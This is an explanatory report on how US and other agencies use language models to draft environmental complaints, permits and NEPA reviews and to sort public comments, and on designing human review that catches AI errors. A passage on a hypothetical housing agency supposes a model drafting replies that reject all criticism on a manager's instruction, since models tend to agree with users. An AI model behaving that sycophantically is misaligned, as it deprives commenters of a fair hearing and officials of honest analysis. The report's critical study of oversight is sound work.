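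Landlords must generally disclose known lead paint hazards in homes built before 1978. Suppose the AI misreads 1986 as 1968 in a scanned property record and drafts a complaint against the landlord. The draft would cite the right rule, include a plausible penalty and contain no visible mistake. An official could edit it carefully and still wrongly accuse the landlord, unless they also checked the scan.

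EPA's promise does not specify whether officials will examine the evidence before reading the draft or only read the draft and sign it. In both cases a person would make the final determination, and it might not be clear afterwards which kind of review took place. Aidala and Hansen (2025), in *Environmental AI in 2025*, ask how EPA will document the influence of AI in its administrative records, and note that it has issued no comprehensive guidance on the question.

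The landlord would have better protection than a debtor in New South Wales, because EPA normally has to offer a hearing before it imposes a fine. But a small landlord may pay the fine because a lawyer would cost more. In that case, nobody in government will have compared the draft with the evidence, except perhaps the official who approved it.

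## Drafting permits and environmental reviews with language models

EPA's planned lead paint tool would draft complaints that an official could check against a few records. But a permit or environmental review can depend on years of monitoring data, hundreds of pages of studies and thousands of letters from the public. If a language model drafts the document from this material, the official who signs it may never have seen most of the evidence.

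Most published tests of language models for drafting permits and environmental reviews concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, such as approving a mine or a pipeline. The most thorough kind of study, an environmental impact statement, describes the project, its likely effects and the alternatives, and agencies have traditionally published a draft for public comment. These statements took four and a half years on average, according to 2020 figures cited in Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025). Few projects need one. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) reports that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions went through "categorical exclusions", which exempt routine types of action from detailed review. Tools for drafting impact statements therefore apply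 to a small share of cases, but these tend to involve the larger projects.

### What agencies use the models for

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, develops PermitAI, a set of tools that draw on a collection of more than 140,000 past NEPA documents. The table describes each tool, based on Department of Energy slides, and gives a mistake that its user could easily miss.

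| Tool | What it does | A mistake that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | Finds past reviews by keyword or topic | A relevant review does not appear |
| ChatNEPA | Answers questions about past reviews, summarises and compares them | The summary omits an important qualification |
| EngageNEPA | Lists opportunities for the public to take part | A meeting is not on the list |
| CommentNEPA | Splits letters from the public into separate comments and sorts them by topic | An objection disappears or ends up under the wrong topic |
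| WriteNEPA | Writes first drafts for experts to revise | The draft omits an effect or an alternative |

More than 200 federal evaluators were testing SearchNEPA in August 2025, according to PNNL (2025). PermitAI seems to have remained mostly a test system in 2026. In May the Department of Energy still called it "emerging", and Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* reports that federal staff were its main testers and that most tools for the public were not yet available. PNNL describes the tools as support for experts, with agencies making the decisions.

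The document collection has gaps that a user might not notice. Clean Air Task Force found that data from some key agencies were still limited. According to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center, PermitAI's presenters also acknowledged that the system does not track whether anyone challenged a past review in court. An official looking for a review to copy could therefore pick one that a judge had rejected.

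EPA has its own tools, including the Region 8 pilot for public comments. For new chemicals, it is developing an "AI Chemist Assistant" and a tool called EcoVault to scan and summarise safety data, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews*. But a law firm's review, Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence*, concluded in 2026 that the agency's use of AI lagged behind its stated intentions.

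Other agencies also use AI on public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which reproduces part of a Bloomberg story, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. This sorting doesn't help much with the agency's legal duty, which is to answer significant points rather than count votes, because a commenter who supports a rule can still identify a serious mistake in it.

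Some states are trying similar tools for permits. South Carolina is trying Permit Pro, and Mondaq's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* mentions a Minnesota project on environmental permits and a California project on rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires.

### Tests of answering questions and drafting

*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes NEPAQuAD, an early test of how well models answer questions about environmental impact statements. Experts chose 90 passages from nine statements, the longest nearly 900 pages, and GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about the passages. The researchers removed the faulty ones and put the remaining 1,590 questions to five models, including GPT-4.

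All five models did best when the researchers gave them the passage that contained the answer. They did worse when software searched the statement for relevant passages, and worse again when they received the whole statement. Developers have since replaced all five with much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance. The test also had little to do with drafting, since almost half of the questions were closed ones, such as whether a definition included biological studies, and only 11 involved solving a problem. But the result is still a reason for officials to check whether a model has found the right passages, because nobody supplies them when it drafts a real review.

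PNNL and OpenAI have since built DraftNEPABench, which tests whether AI agents can write sections of an impact statement. Before then, there had been few rigorous tests of drafting in regulatory work, partly because most permitting documents were hard to obtain, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business article *PNNL, OpenAI team up on AI tool for federal permitting*. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had to read long technical documents, check facts across them and write a section that met specific legal criteria. Nineteen NEPA experts rated the drafts from 1 to 5 for structure, clarity, accuracy and use of references, the trade site Blockchain News reports.

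The site puts the potential saving at one to five hours per subsection, while gentic.news' *AI Meets Infrastructure* puts it at about 15 percent of drafting time. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would probably write better drafts. But drafts also have to be reviewed, and if a draft saves its author two hours but a careful reviewer needs three extra hours to trace its claims, the agency loses an hour overall.

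### The test of CommentNEPA

The most detailed results for a comment tool come from its own developers. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, describe how CommentNEPA processes a batch of letters:

1. A language model summarises each letter.
2. It lists the writer's concerns and supports each one with quotations. Ordinary software then checks that the quotations really appear in the letter.
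3. It assigns each concern to one or more topics, such as "cultural resources", following instructions from the experts.
4. It summarises each topic, with references to the original letters.

The system records every instruction, input and output, so an expert can trace a sentence in a topic summary back to the letter it came from. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) adds that users can change the sorting.

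Experts don't have time to check every output, so the developers designed the system to learn from a few ratings. A language model also rates each output, and the system compares its rating with an expert's whenever one is available:

error of the automatic rating = (expert's rating − model's rating)²

The system tries different wordings of the instructions and increasingly uses those that have produced small errors. It then uses the automatic ratings to improve the summaries and the sorting. This makes good use of the experts' time, but it means a model checks most of the work. If the experts never rate a letter about, say, tribal fishing rights, they can't correct how the model handles that subject.

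In the published test, Raab and colleagues ran the tool by itself on 1,616 letters, with no expert rating anything, and compared the results with what experts had marked years earlier when they prepared the official documents.

| Subject of the letters | Letters | Sentences quoted by the tool that experts had marked | Sentences marked by experts that the tool quoted | Topics chosen by experts that the tool also chose | Topics chosen by the tool that experts had also chosen |
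|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel factory | 49 | 91% | 47% | 57% | 54% |
| Nuclear power plant | 82 | 58% | 30% | 42% | 37% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 81% | 18% | 49% | 50% |
| Solar energy on public land | 1,198 | 73% | 24% | 51% | 36% |
| All | 1,616 | 74% | 23% | 50% | 38% |

The tool missed half of the topics that experts had found in the letters and more than three-quarters of the sentences they had marked. These figures are hard to interpret as error rates because the tool and the experts had somewhat different tasks. The tool extracts a few quotations to support each concern, while some experts mark whole pages to preserve the context. The tool can also put one concern under several topics, but the experts put each passage under only one. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the tool's mistakes without knowing how often two experts agree about the same letter.

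Raab and colleagues are too generous when they call the output "comparable to those of subject matter experts". They write that the tool very rarely quotes sentences that experts had not considered substantive, but about a quarter of the sentences it quoted were of that kind. They acknowledge that the tool may lose critical information, especially from long letters. The share of expert-marked sentences that it quoted fell as letters got longer. This is worrying because the longest letters probably include many from organisations with lawyers and scientists, whose objections are often the most detailed.

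The paper describes the tool as capable of "dramatically accelerating" the work, but it doesn't measure time saved or human review. To measure human review, researchers would have to give experts the tool's output, count the missing objections they notice and time their review.

### Why a draft is harder to check than a flag

A flag makes one claim, and the reviewer can look at the evidence and accept or reject it. A draft makes hundreds of claims. If each of *n* claims has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then:

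chance that the draft contains no errors = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a draft makes 200 claims and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, only about 13 percent of drafts would be free of errors. A reviewer who caught four out of five errors would raise that to 67 percent, so a third of the approved drafts would still contain at least one. The override rate is of little use here, because an official who corrects thirty sentences has clearly read the draft but may have missed the one sentence that understates the pollution.

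Omissions are worse because there is nothing on the page to correct. Raab and colleagues reproduce a letter whose author wanted the government to choose "Alternative 5" for solar development, with few or no exceptions. CommentNEPA recorded the support for Alternative 5 but not the request to limit exceptions. The request was still in one of the attached quotations, but a reviewer who read only the list of concerns would not have known that anything was missing.

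The same could happen in EPA's Region 8 pilot. EPA does not classify the pilot as high-impact because the agency does not consider the AI's output the "principal basis" for a decision. That reasoning holds only if officials also read the letters. The pilot may work better than CommentNEPA did in its test, but EPA would need to compare the summaries with the letters to find out.

Language models could help find omissions as well as cause them. For example, *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) uses a language model as a judge in an audit of how EPA responds to public comments. Someone would still have to check the model's judgments on a sample of letters.

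A fluent draft also influences what the reviewer thinks about. If a model drafts a wastewater permit for our food plant and devotes three good pages to ammonia, the reviewer will probably check the ammonia limit but may not ask why the draft doesn't mention the warm water that the plant also discharges. An official who wrote the permit from the plant's data would have had to decide what to cover.

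Permit renewals are easier in one respect, because software can mark every difference between the old permit and the new draft. But the most serious mistake may be a sentence that has not changed. If a town has started taking drinking water downstream since the last permit, the old limits may no longer be safe, and the comparison would not show it. A presenter at a conference of NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, made a similar objection to using AI in NEPA reviews, saying that AI relies on patterns that carry over from one case to another, while the law requires an analysis of the particular site.

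### Invented sources and EPA's verification rule

Language models sometimes cite studies that don't exist. The best-known suspected case in a US government document is the May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which covers chemical exposure among other subjects. Mondaq's article on NEPA also uses it as a warning. Officials published the report without noticing that several of the studies it cited did not exist. Journalists at the news site NOTUS discovered this by looking up the references and contacting some of the supposed authors. The White House blamed formatting problems and corrected the report.

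There seem to be no documented cases of invented citations in an official environmental review or permit. That could be because staff catch them, because agencies still use language models mainly in tests, or because few people look up the references in an impact statement.

Checking a citation takes longer than producing one. A model can add 100 references to a draft in minutes. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to find each source and read the relevant part, checking them all takes about 17 hours. Software can do some of the checking quickly. CommentNEPA, for example, confirms that a quotation appears in a letter, and a similar check could confirm that a cited study exists. But a real study can still contradict the sentence that cites it. If a draft cites a fish survey as evidence that a stream has no trout, someone has to read the survey to see whether the surveyors looked in the right place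 and season.

EPA's policy requires people to verify all AI-generated conclusions, according to Environmental Health News. This is a sensible rule against invented facts, because a chemist can compare the AI's summary of a toxicity study with the study itself and correct a wrong dose. But the rule applies to the conclusions the AI has produced, so a chemist could follow it perfectly and never learn about a second study the tool missed. Researchers also worry about weak or incomplete data, and about company data that outsiders can't use to repeat the check because EPA can't publish it.

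In April 2026, EPA published a draft plan for the evidence it will use in its decisions, including the use of AI in water pollution permits. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports environmental staff in government, objects in *EPA Embrace of AI Yields More Questions Than Answers* (2026) that EPA assumes AI will make permitting more efficient without explaining how. It also objects that EPA promises to rely on "key individuals" and consult experts without saying how it will choose them. PEER adds that the agency is losing much of its scientific capacity at the same time.

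PEER has no evidence that a particular tool has failed, and a draft plan is naturally less detailed than a manual. PEER's complaint about the experts still matters, because the verification rule depends on people who know enough to notice a mistake. A permit writer with no training in fish biology could confirm that a draft quotes the fish survey correctly without realising that the survey was useless.

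### Whether officials must write their own reasons

Law professor Bridget Dooling considers AI-written justifications for regulations unlawful, however carefully officials check them. Her argument in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* starts from the legal duty of US regulators to give written reasons for their decisions, a duty she thinks is stronger for them than for judges or legislators. Writing is also part of thinking. Judges sometimes find that a ruling which seemed right "doesn't write", because putting the reasons into words exposes a flaw. An official who lets someone else write the reasons skips that test and so, in Dooling's view, breaches the duty. Editing the draft doesn't fulfil the duty either, because a busy editor is likely to accept the way the draft frames the problem.

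She mainly criticizes DOGE's plan to remove half of all federal regulations with 7 percent of the human work this would normally take. To address worries about legality, lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. At two minutes a page, a lawyer could read 15 pages in that time, with none left for comments or studies. Reading the longest impact statement in NEPAQuAD at that speed would take about 30 hours.

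Senior officials have never written most of what they sign. Staff write drafts and managers edit them. Dooling accepts this practice because she regards a rule as the work of the whole agency, not of one person. She objects to drafts from outside the agency, whether from companies, contractors or machines.

Environmental reviews are a harder case for her because outsiders have long written them. Consultants prepare many impact statements, and since 2023 NEPA has allowed the company seeking approval to prepare the document under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. Since Congress lets a mining company draft the study of its own mine, it is hard to argue that the law forbids a language model from drafting the chapter on soils. Courts elsewhere have also been permissive. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the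 Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) describes how the British rule against delegating decisions came to allow a great deal of delegation, but doubts that the rule is adequate for algorithms.

But a human drafter can raise doubts that a language model may not. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a housing agency that uses AI to analyse comments on a proposed rule and draft the replies. The public might get longer and more individual answers than usual, although nobody at the agency had read even the best comments in full. A manager could also instruct the model to reject all criticism. An employee given the same instruction might develop doubts while writing and tell the manager. Aida thinks a model is less likely to resist, partly because many models tend to agree with their users.

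Critics of the current process reply that human officials often commit to a proposal long before the public comments on it, so they may not consider the comments sincerely either. Aida concedes this may be true but expects AI to make it worse. Neither side has much evidence. The claim that writing changes officials' minds rests mostly on experience and anecdotes, and nobody seems to have compared the decisions of officials who wrote their own reasons with those of officials who edited a draft written by AI.

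Dooling's argument is most convincing for the part of a decision that weighs competing interests. After an impact statement, the agency explains its choice in a separate document, the record of decision. An official could reasonably accept a machine's draft of the statement's traffic chapter and still write the explanation of why the project's benefits justify the damage to a wetland. Her argument is much weaker for a routine permit renewal that mostly repeats standard conditions, because the official needs to check the facts more than develop new reasoning.

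### A test of whether the agency adopted the analysis

Another proposal would let agencies use AI-generated analysis if they can show that they have adopted its reasoning as their own. It comes from an article on environmental decision-making, which the commercial website OwnYourAI summarises in *Who Speaks for the Algorithm?*. Under the proposal, courts would ask whether the reasoning belongs to the agency before asking whether it is reliable. An accurate forecast that no official understood would fail, because judges defer to an agency's judgement and the agency would not have exercised any.

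The article calls its proposal the Attribution and Adoption Test. An agency would have to show three things:

- **Institutional control and adoption.** Identifiable officials understood the analysis, made the decision and answer for it.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The agency recorded where the data came from, checked that the model suited local conditions, and explained how it works and how uncertain the results are.
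- **Public traceability.** The agency announced early that it would use AI, labelled the parts that AI produced and responded to comments about them.

In one of the article's examples, a contractor's model estimates a gas pipeline's greenhouse gas emissions, and the agency copies the result into its impact statement. The analysis fails the test if the file contains no sign that staff examined the model. It passes if named staff reviewed the data, changed the assumed methane leak rate for documented reasons, explained the uncertainty and formally adopted the result.

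The test requires much more than a signature, and some of it resembles what the Dutch court required for AERIUS. It also gives judges something to look for in the file, so they don't have to guess what an official was thinking. Saren similarly concludes that impact statements written with AI may be especially vulnerable in court if the agency can't trace the reasons behind them.

An agency could produce most of these records without much thought, perhaps even with the same language model. A file might name a review team and explain the uncertainty clearly even if the team spent only half an hour on it. The test works better if the agency must keep the original AI draft and every change to it, because a judge could then see whether staff had changed anything important. Even then, the judge could not be sure how carefully staff had reviewed the draft, since a good draft may need few changes.

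Officials also struggle to make an analysis their own if they don't notice the choices in it. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophy article on AI decision support, argues that a decision belongs to a person only if its value judgements reflect that person's own. Software that seems only to describe facts can contain such judgements. CommentNEPA, for instance, has to determine which parts of a letter are substantive. If it drops a neighbour's complaint about the smell from our food plant as too vague to matter, the permit writer acts on that judgement without knowing anyone complained.

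## Design choices that make review effective

Telling the permit writer to be more careful would not recover a complaint that the software has dropped. Yet most policies on human oversight do little more than that. Of the 41 policies Green examined from around the world, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and only seven ask for "meaningful" human input, without defining it precisely.

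Green argues that people can't reliably do what human review policies ask, and that these policies make flawed tools look safe. An agency can promote software as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff check the results. For example, Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

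Reviewers can also be blamed for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed the police. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Similarly, if EPA wrongly accused a landlord because AI had misread a document, the agency could blame the official who approved the draft, not the managers who decided how many drafts that official had to approve.

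Even excellent reviewers couldn't make up for a model with the wrong target, such as the number of violators instead of the amount of pollution.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would make the agency justify a tool before anyone uses it. The agency would write a report that answers four questions:

1. Is this use acceptable at all? Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police.
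2. How much discretion does the decision need? Predicting which sites break the rules needs little, but deciding whether an emergency excuses a farmer's violation needs a lot.
3. Has the tool passed rigorous and transparent tests for this particular task?
4. Do people make better decisions with the tool, and can they catch its errors? The agency would test this with volunteers, then with its own staff, and keep monitoring after adoption.

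The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. A city council could vote on it, as the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. A federal agency could publish it for comment, as agencies do with proposed regulations.

This procedure would not always increase human involvement. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it.

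The fourth question is the most useful addition to current rules, because even the US memo M-25-21 does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch.

Green concedes that getting the public to take part in governing algorithms remains an open challenge. In environmental enforcement, regulated companies would have lawyers to comment on a new targeting model, while the neighbours of an overlooked polluter might never hear about it.

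Green also puts the burden of proof only on the automated tool. When the evidence is unclear, he would leave the decision to people, although agencies rarely have to prove that their staff choose well. In the hazardous waste field test, the model found severe violations nearly twice as often as EPA's staff did, so waiting a year for public approval could leave many violators uninspected. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a limited trial before approval, provided the agency measures how well its staff and the tool work together.

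Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. Much of his evidence comes from courts and policing, whereas Wisconsin's desk reviewers raised the share of correct flags from 12 to 52 percent. This is a good reason to run the tests he proposes, since some reviewers would probably pass them.

### What the reviewer is there to do

To test reviewers, an agency has to decide what counts as success. In a law review article also called *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons for including a person: to correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, respect the dignity of the people affected, bear responsibility, show that somebody has done something about the risks, slow the process down, protect jobs, or help people use the system. They find that policymakers rarely say which of these a person is there to do.

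What a reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains the result must understand how the software reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. If the agency only wants somebody to blame, it can choose a person with no power at all. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for its failures.

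The aims of catching mistakes and having someone answer for decisions can conflict. A reviewer who judges a satellite image without seeing the model's score is well placed to notice a mistake, but can't tell the farmer why the model picked that field. A senior official can answer to a court for a thousand penalty notices, but won't have time to check them all. An agency that wants both will probably need different people for the two jobs.

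Crootof and colleagues also describe a case in which human review left many errors uncorrected. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, and 44 percent were wrong when someone had reviewed them. The reviewers may have helped a lot, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Still, a 44 percent error rate after review supports Green's view that an agency should fix or abandon a tool this bad.

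### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS rejects twelve common assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, or will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Others concern how people and machines interact:

- that automation does not influence human judgement
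- that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it
- that reviewers have real authority, and the practical means, to override the system
- that people and machines together work better than either alone
- that explanations improve oversight
- that a reviewer can make up for a defective system.

The last three concern the reviewers. Organisations assume that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

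The EDPS takes its standard for effective review from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the job. To meet this standard, the EDPS asks organisations for decent working conditions, enough time, training that includes examples of the system failing, clear displays and regular external audits. It also suggests second reviewers, checks on a sample of decisions and a way for affected people to report errors.

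The paper is more detailed than the laws on human oversight, but it is guidance and does not interpret the law. Its evidence is uneven. For instance, it recommends explainable systems while warning that explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong output. It calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works, which would help agencies choose among its suggestions.

### Eight measures and the evidence for them

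The table lists measures an agency could take, with the kind of evidence behind each. "Recommended" means the support comes mainly from expert advice and indirect evidence.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the score | Tested, with success in some tasks and failure in at least one | Time and frustration |
| Show uncertainty and source data | Tested, with mixed results | Reviewers may trust a source without reading it |
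| Insert cases with known answers | In use in X-ray security screening | Time, and a supply of realistic cases |
| Add a second reviewer | Established in breast screening, but no clear benefit in a flight simulator | Up to twice the staff time |
| Limit cases per hour | Recommended | More staff or fewer cases |
| Allow overrides without penalty | Recommended | More mistaken overrides |
| Require reasons for agreeing and overriding | Some experimental support | Time, and the risk of standard phrases |
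| Audit dismissed flags at random | Recommended | Extra site visits |

### Judging before seeing the score

If reviewers see the score first, they may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The agency can hide the score until reviewers have recorded their own judgement, which is an example of what researchers call *cognitive forcing*. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments with one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing measures failed in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard.

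Many people dislike having to make an independent judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which the most effective measures were often the ones participants found frustrating or cumbersome. An independent judgement also takes nearly as long as doing the work without the software. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants overseeing an AI that graded tests began by grading all the tests themselves. Some later proposed focusing on the tests where they expected the AI to do worst, such as those with zero or full marks.

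A reviewer who receives only flagged images knows that the model flagged each one, even if the score is hidden. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in images that the model did not flag. Reviewing these extra images takes time, but it also gives reviewers a chance to find violations the model missed.

Before opening an AI draft, permit writers could similarly list the pollutants and questions they expect it to cover. They would then notice that the food plant's draft permit left out warm water.

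### Showing uncertainty and source data

A reviewer can only correct a flag by comparing it with something, so it seems obvious that the agency should provide the original evidence. Experiments partly support this. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if the AI expressed doubt with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording.

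*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent results for both confidence scores and training. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

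The evidence should therefore be quick to check, like the summer images that helped Wisconsin's reviewers recognise hedges. A link to a folder of 200 files would be much less useful.

Reviewers also need to be told what scores mean. In Wisconsin, specialists confirmed manure for only about 35 percent of the flags that scored above 0.8, although a score of 0.8 sounds like an 80 percent chance. Telling reviewers that about one in three such flags had turned out to be manure would be more informative. They should see this figure after recording their first judgement, so that it doesn't influence that judgement.

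An agency can't tell whether a display works by asking reviewers how confident they feel. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often very confident while missing these errors, partly because they ran only generic checks that could not have exposed them.

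### Cases with known answers

Security staff who examine X-ray images also lose focus because real threats are so rare. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers alert, but doesn't report how much it improves detection.

An environmental agency could test reviewers by adding flags to their queue that it already knows are wrong, such as a hedge mistaken for manure, and others it knows are correct. It could then measure how often reviewers accept a mistake and how often they dismiss a real case. Reviewers must not know which cases are tests, and the agency must remove those cases before anyone sends an inspector or a penalty notice. The test cases must also be as difficult as real ones, or the reviewers will look better than they are.

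Agencies should keep testing reviewers after training. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends checking whether officials can still detect failures after using a tool repeatedly. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but periodic checks would reveal any such decline.

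### Why the override rate proves little

Without cases like these, agencies and auditors tend to look at the override rate. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time. But even careful officers would rarely override a system that is usually right. A high override rate, such as Wisconsin's 77 percent, is just as ambiguous, because it could reflect a poor model or overly sceptical reviewers.

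Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement between reviewers and the system as a sign that decisions are automated despite the review. Green points out that an agency can meet this standard by having reviewers override the system more often, even if its decisions don't improve.

Suppose that two offices each review 1,000 flags and reject 60 of them, so both have an override rate of 6 percent. Each office also receives 50 wrong flags and 50 correct ones that the agency has secretly inserted. The share of inserted wrong flags that reviewers reject gives *c*, and the share of inserted correct flags that they reject gives *w*. The agency can then estimate how many of the real flags are wrong:

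share of real flags that are wrong = (override rate − w) / (c − w)

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real flags | 6% | 6% |
| Inserted wrong flags rejected (c) | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Inserted correct flags rejected (w) | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Estimated wrong flags among the 1,000 real ones | 45 | 222 |
| Estimated wrong flags that the office accepts | 5 | 178 |

The override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch mistakes. An office with an accurate model and attentive reviewers can have the same override rate as an office with a much worse model and reviewers who let most of the mistakes through.

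Fifty cases of each kind are enough to tell these offices apart, but not to count the wrong flags precisely. If Office B had rejected two of the inserted correct flags instead of one, the estimate of 222 would fall to 125. An agency that wants a reliable count needs more inserted cases or site visits.

This method works only if someone knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the correct result is disputed for many oversight tasks, such as judging whether a hiring system is fair, and concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove automation bias. This conclusion seems too pessimistic for environmental flags, because whether a dark patch is manure or a hedge is a matter of fact. It applies better to permit decisions that weigh jobs against damage to a wetland.

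### A second reviewer

Two people can review a case in sequence, with the second checking the first's decision, or separately, without knowing what the other decided. The EDPS expects separate review to reduce the influence of the first judgement. Skitka's pairs monitored the same simulated flight together, which may be why they made about as many errors as people working alone.

Breast screening provides a working model. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently and discuss the case with a head radiologist if either finds something suspicious (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* calls double reading an established way to improve accuracy and reduce missed cancers. It also examines whether second readers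 behave differently when they know AI did the first reading.

Applied to flags, this would mean a case goes forward if either reviewer accepts it. If each wrongly dismisses 20 percent of correct flags, and their mistakes are independent, both dismiss only 4 percent. But more wrong flags also get through. If each reviewer accepts 13 percent of wrong flags, which was the rate in Wisconsin if all the dismissals there were right, at least one accepts about 24 percent. The reviewers can remove some of these by discussing them together. In practice, two people with the same training and the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, so the benefit will be smaller than calculated here.

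### Time and freedom to disagree

The EDPS asks for "sufficient" time but doesn't suggest a number. It notes that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes a reviewer much less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. A limit should therefore depend on the task, and an agency could set it by timing careful reviewers on cases with known answers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* offers indirect evidence about the speed of review. With AI support, the average time for double-reading an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13. The share of cancers that radiologists found fell by 7 percent, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28 percent. The study doesn't establish that faster reading caused the drop in detection, and its sample contained an unusually large proportion of cancer cases. An enforcement agency that recorded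 only the time saved would not notice a similar drop in the violations its reviewers found.

A cap on cases per hour mainly prevents managers from assigning more cases than reviewers can properly review, as when the volume at Revenue NSW left about seven seconds per order. It can't ensure that reviewers use the time well.

Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help unemployed people received. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued. An environmental agency should avoid targets for accepted flags and make rejecting a flag as easy as accepting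 it.

More freedom to override can also produce worse decisions. Green cites research in which judges used their discretion mostly to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than a biased one's, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An inspector who wants to stay on good terms with a local factory might similarly use an override to protect it. Agencies therefore need to check overrides without punishing honest mistakes.

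### Written reasons for both answers

Some agencies ask staff for reasons only when they reject a machine's output, which deters careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree. In 2022, Green listed written justifications for overrides among the practices researchers still needed to evaluate.

Asking reviewers for reasons whether they accept or reject a suggestion removes this imbalance. Such measures have reduced overreliance, according to the research summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The reason should name the evidence, for instance "the same line is visible in the July image, so this is a hedge". A general statement that the reviewer considered all relevant information would be useless, and a language model could write it for every case.

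At two minutes each, giving reasons for all 533 of Wisconsin's flags would take reviewers about 18 hours, which is feasible for a two-month programme. Doing the same for Revenue NSW's 4,200 orders a day would take 140 hours every day, so the agency could ask for individual reasons only for a sample of orders.

### Random audits of dismissed flags

Inserted test cases show how reviewers handle familiar kinds of mistake. An agency has to visit some of the dismissed sites to find real violations that reviewers dismissed.

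Suppose Wisconsin had sent specialists to 40 of its 410 dismissed flags, chosen at random, and they had found manure at 4. The best estimate would be 41 cases among all 410, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 95. Together with the 64 confirmed cases, that estimate would mean reviewers had wrongly dismissed about 39 percent of the correct flags. The visits would have added about a third to the department's 123 investigations.

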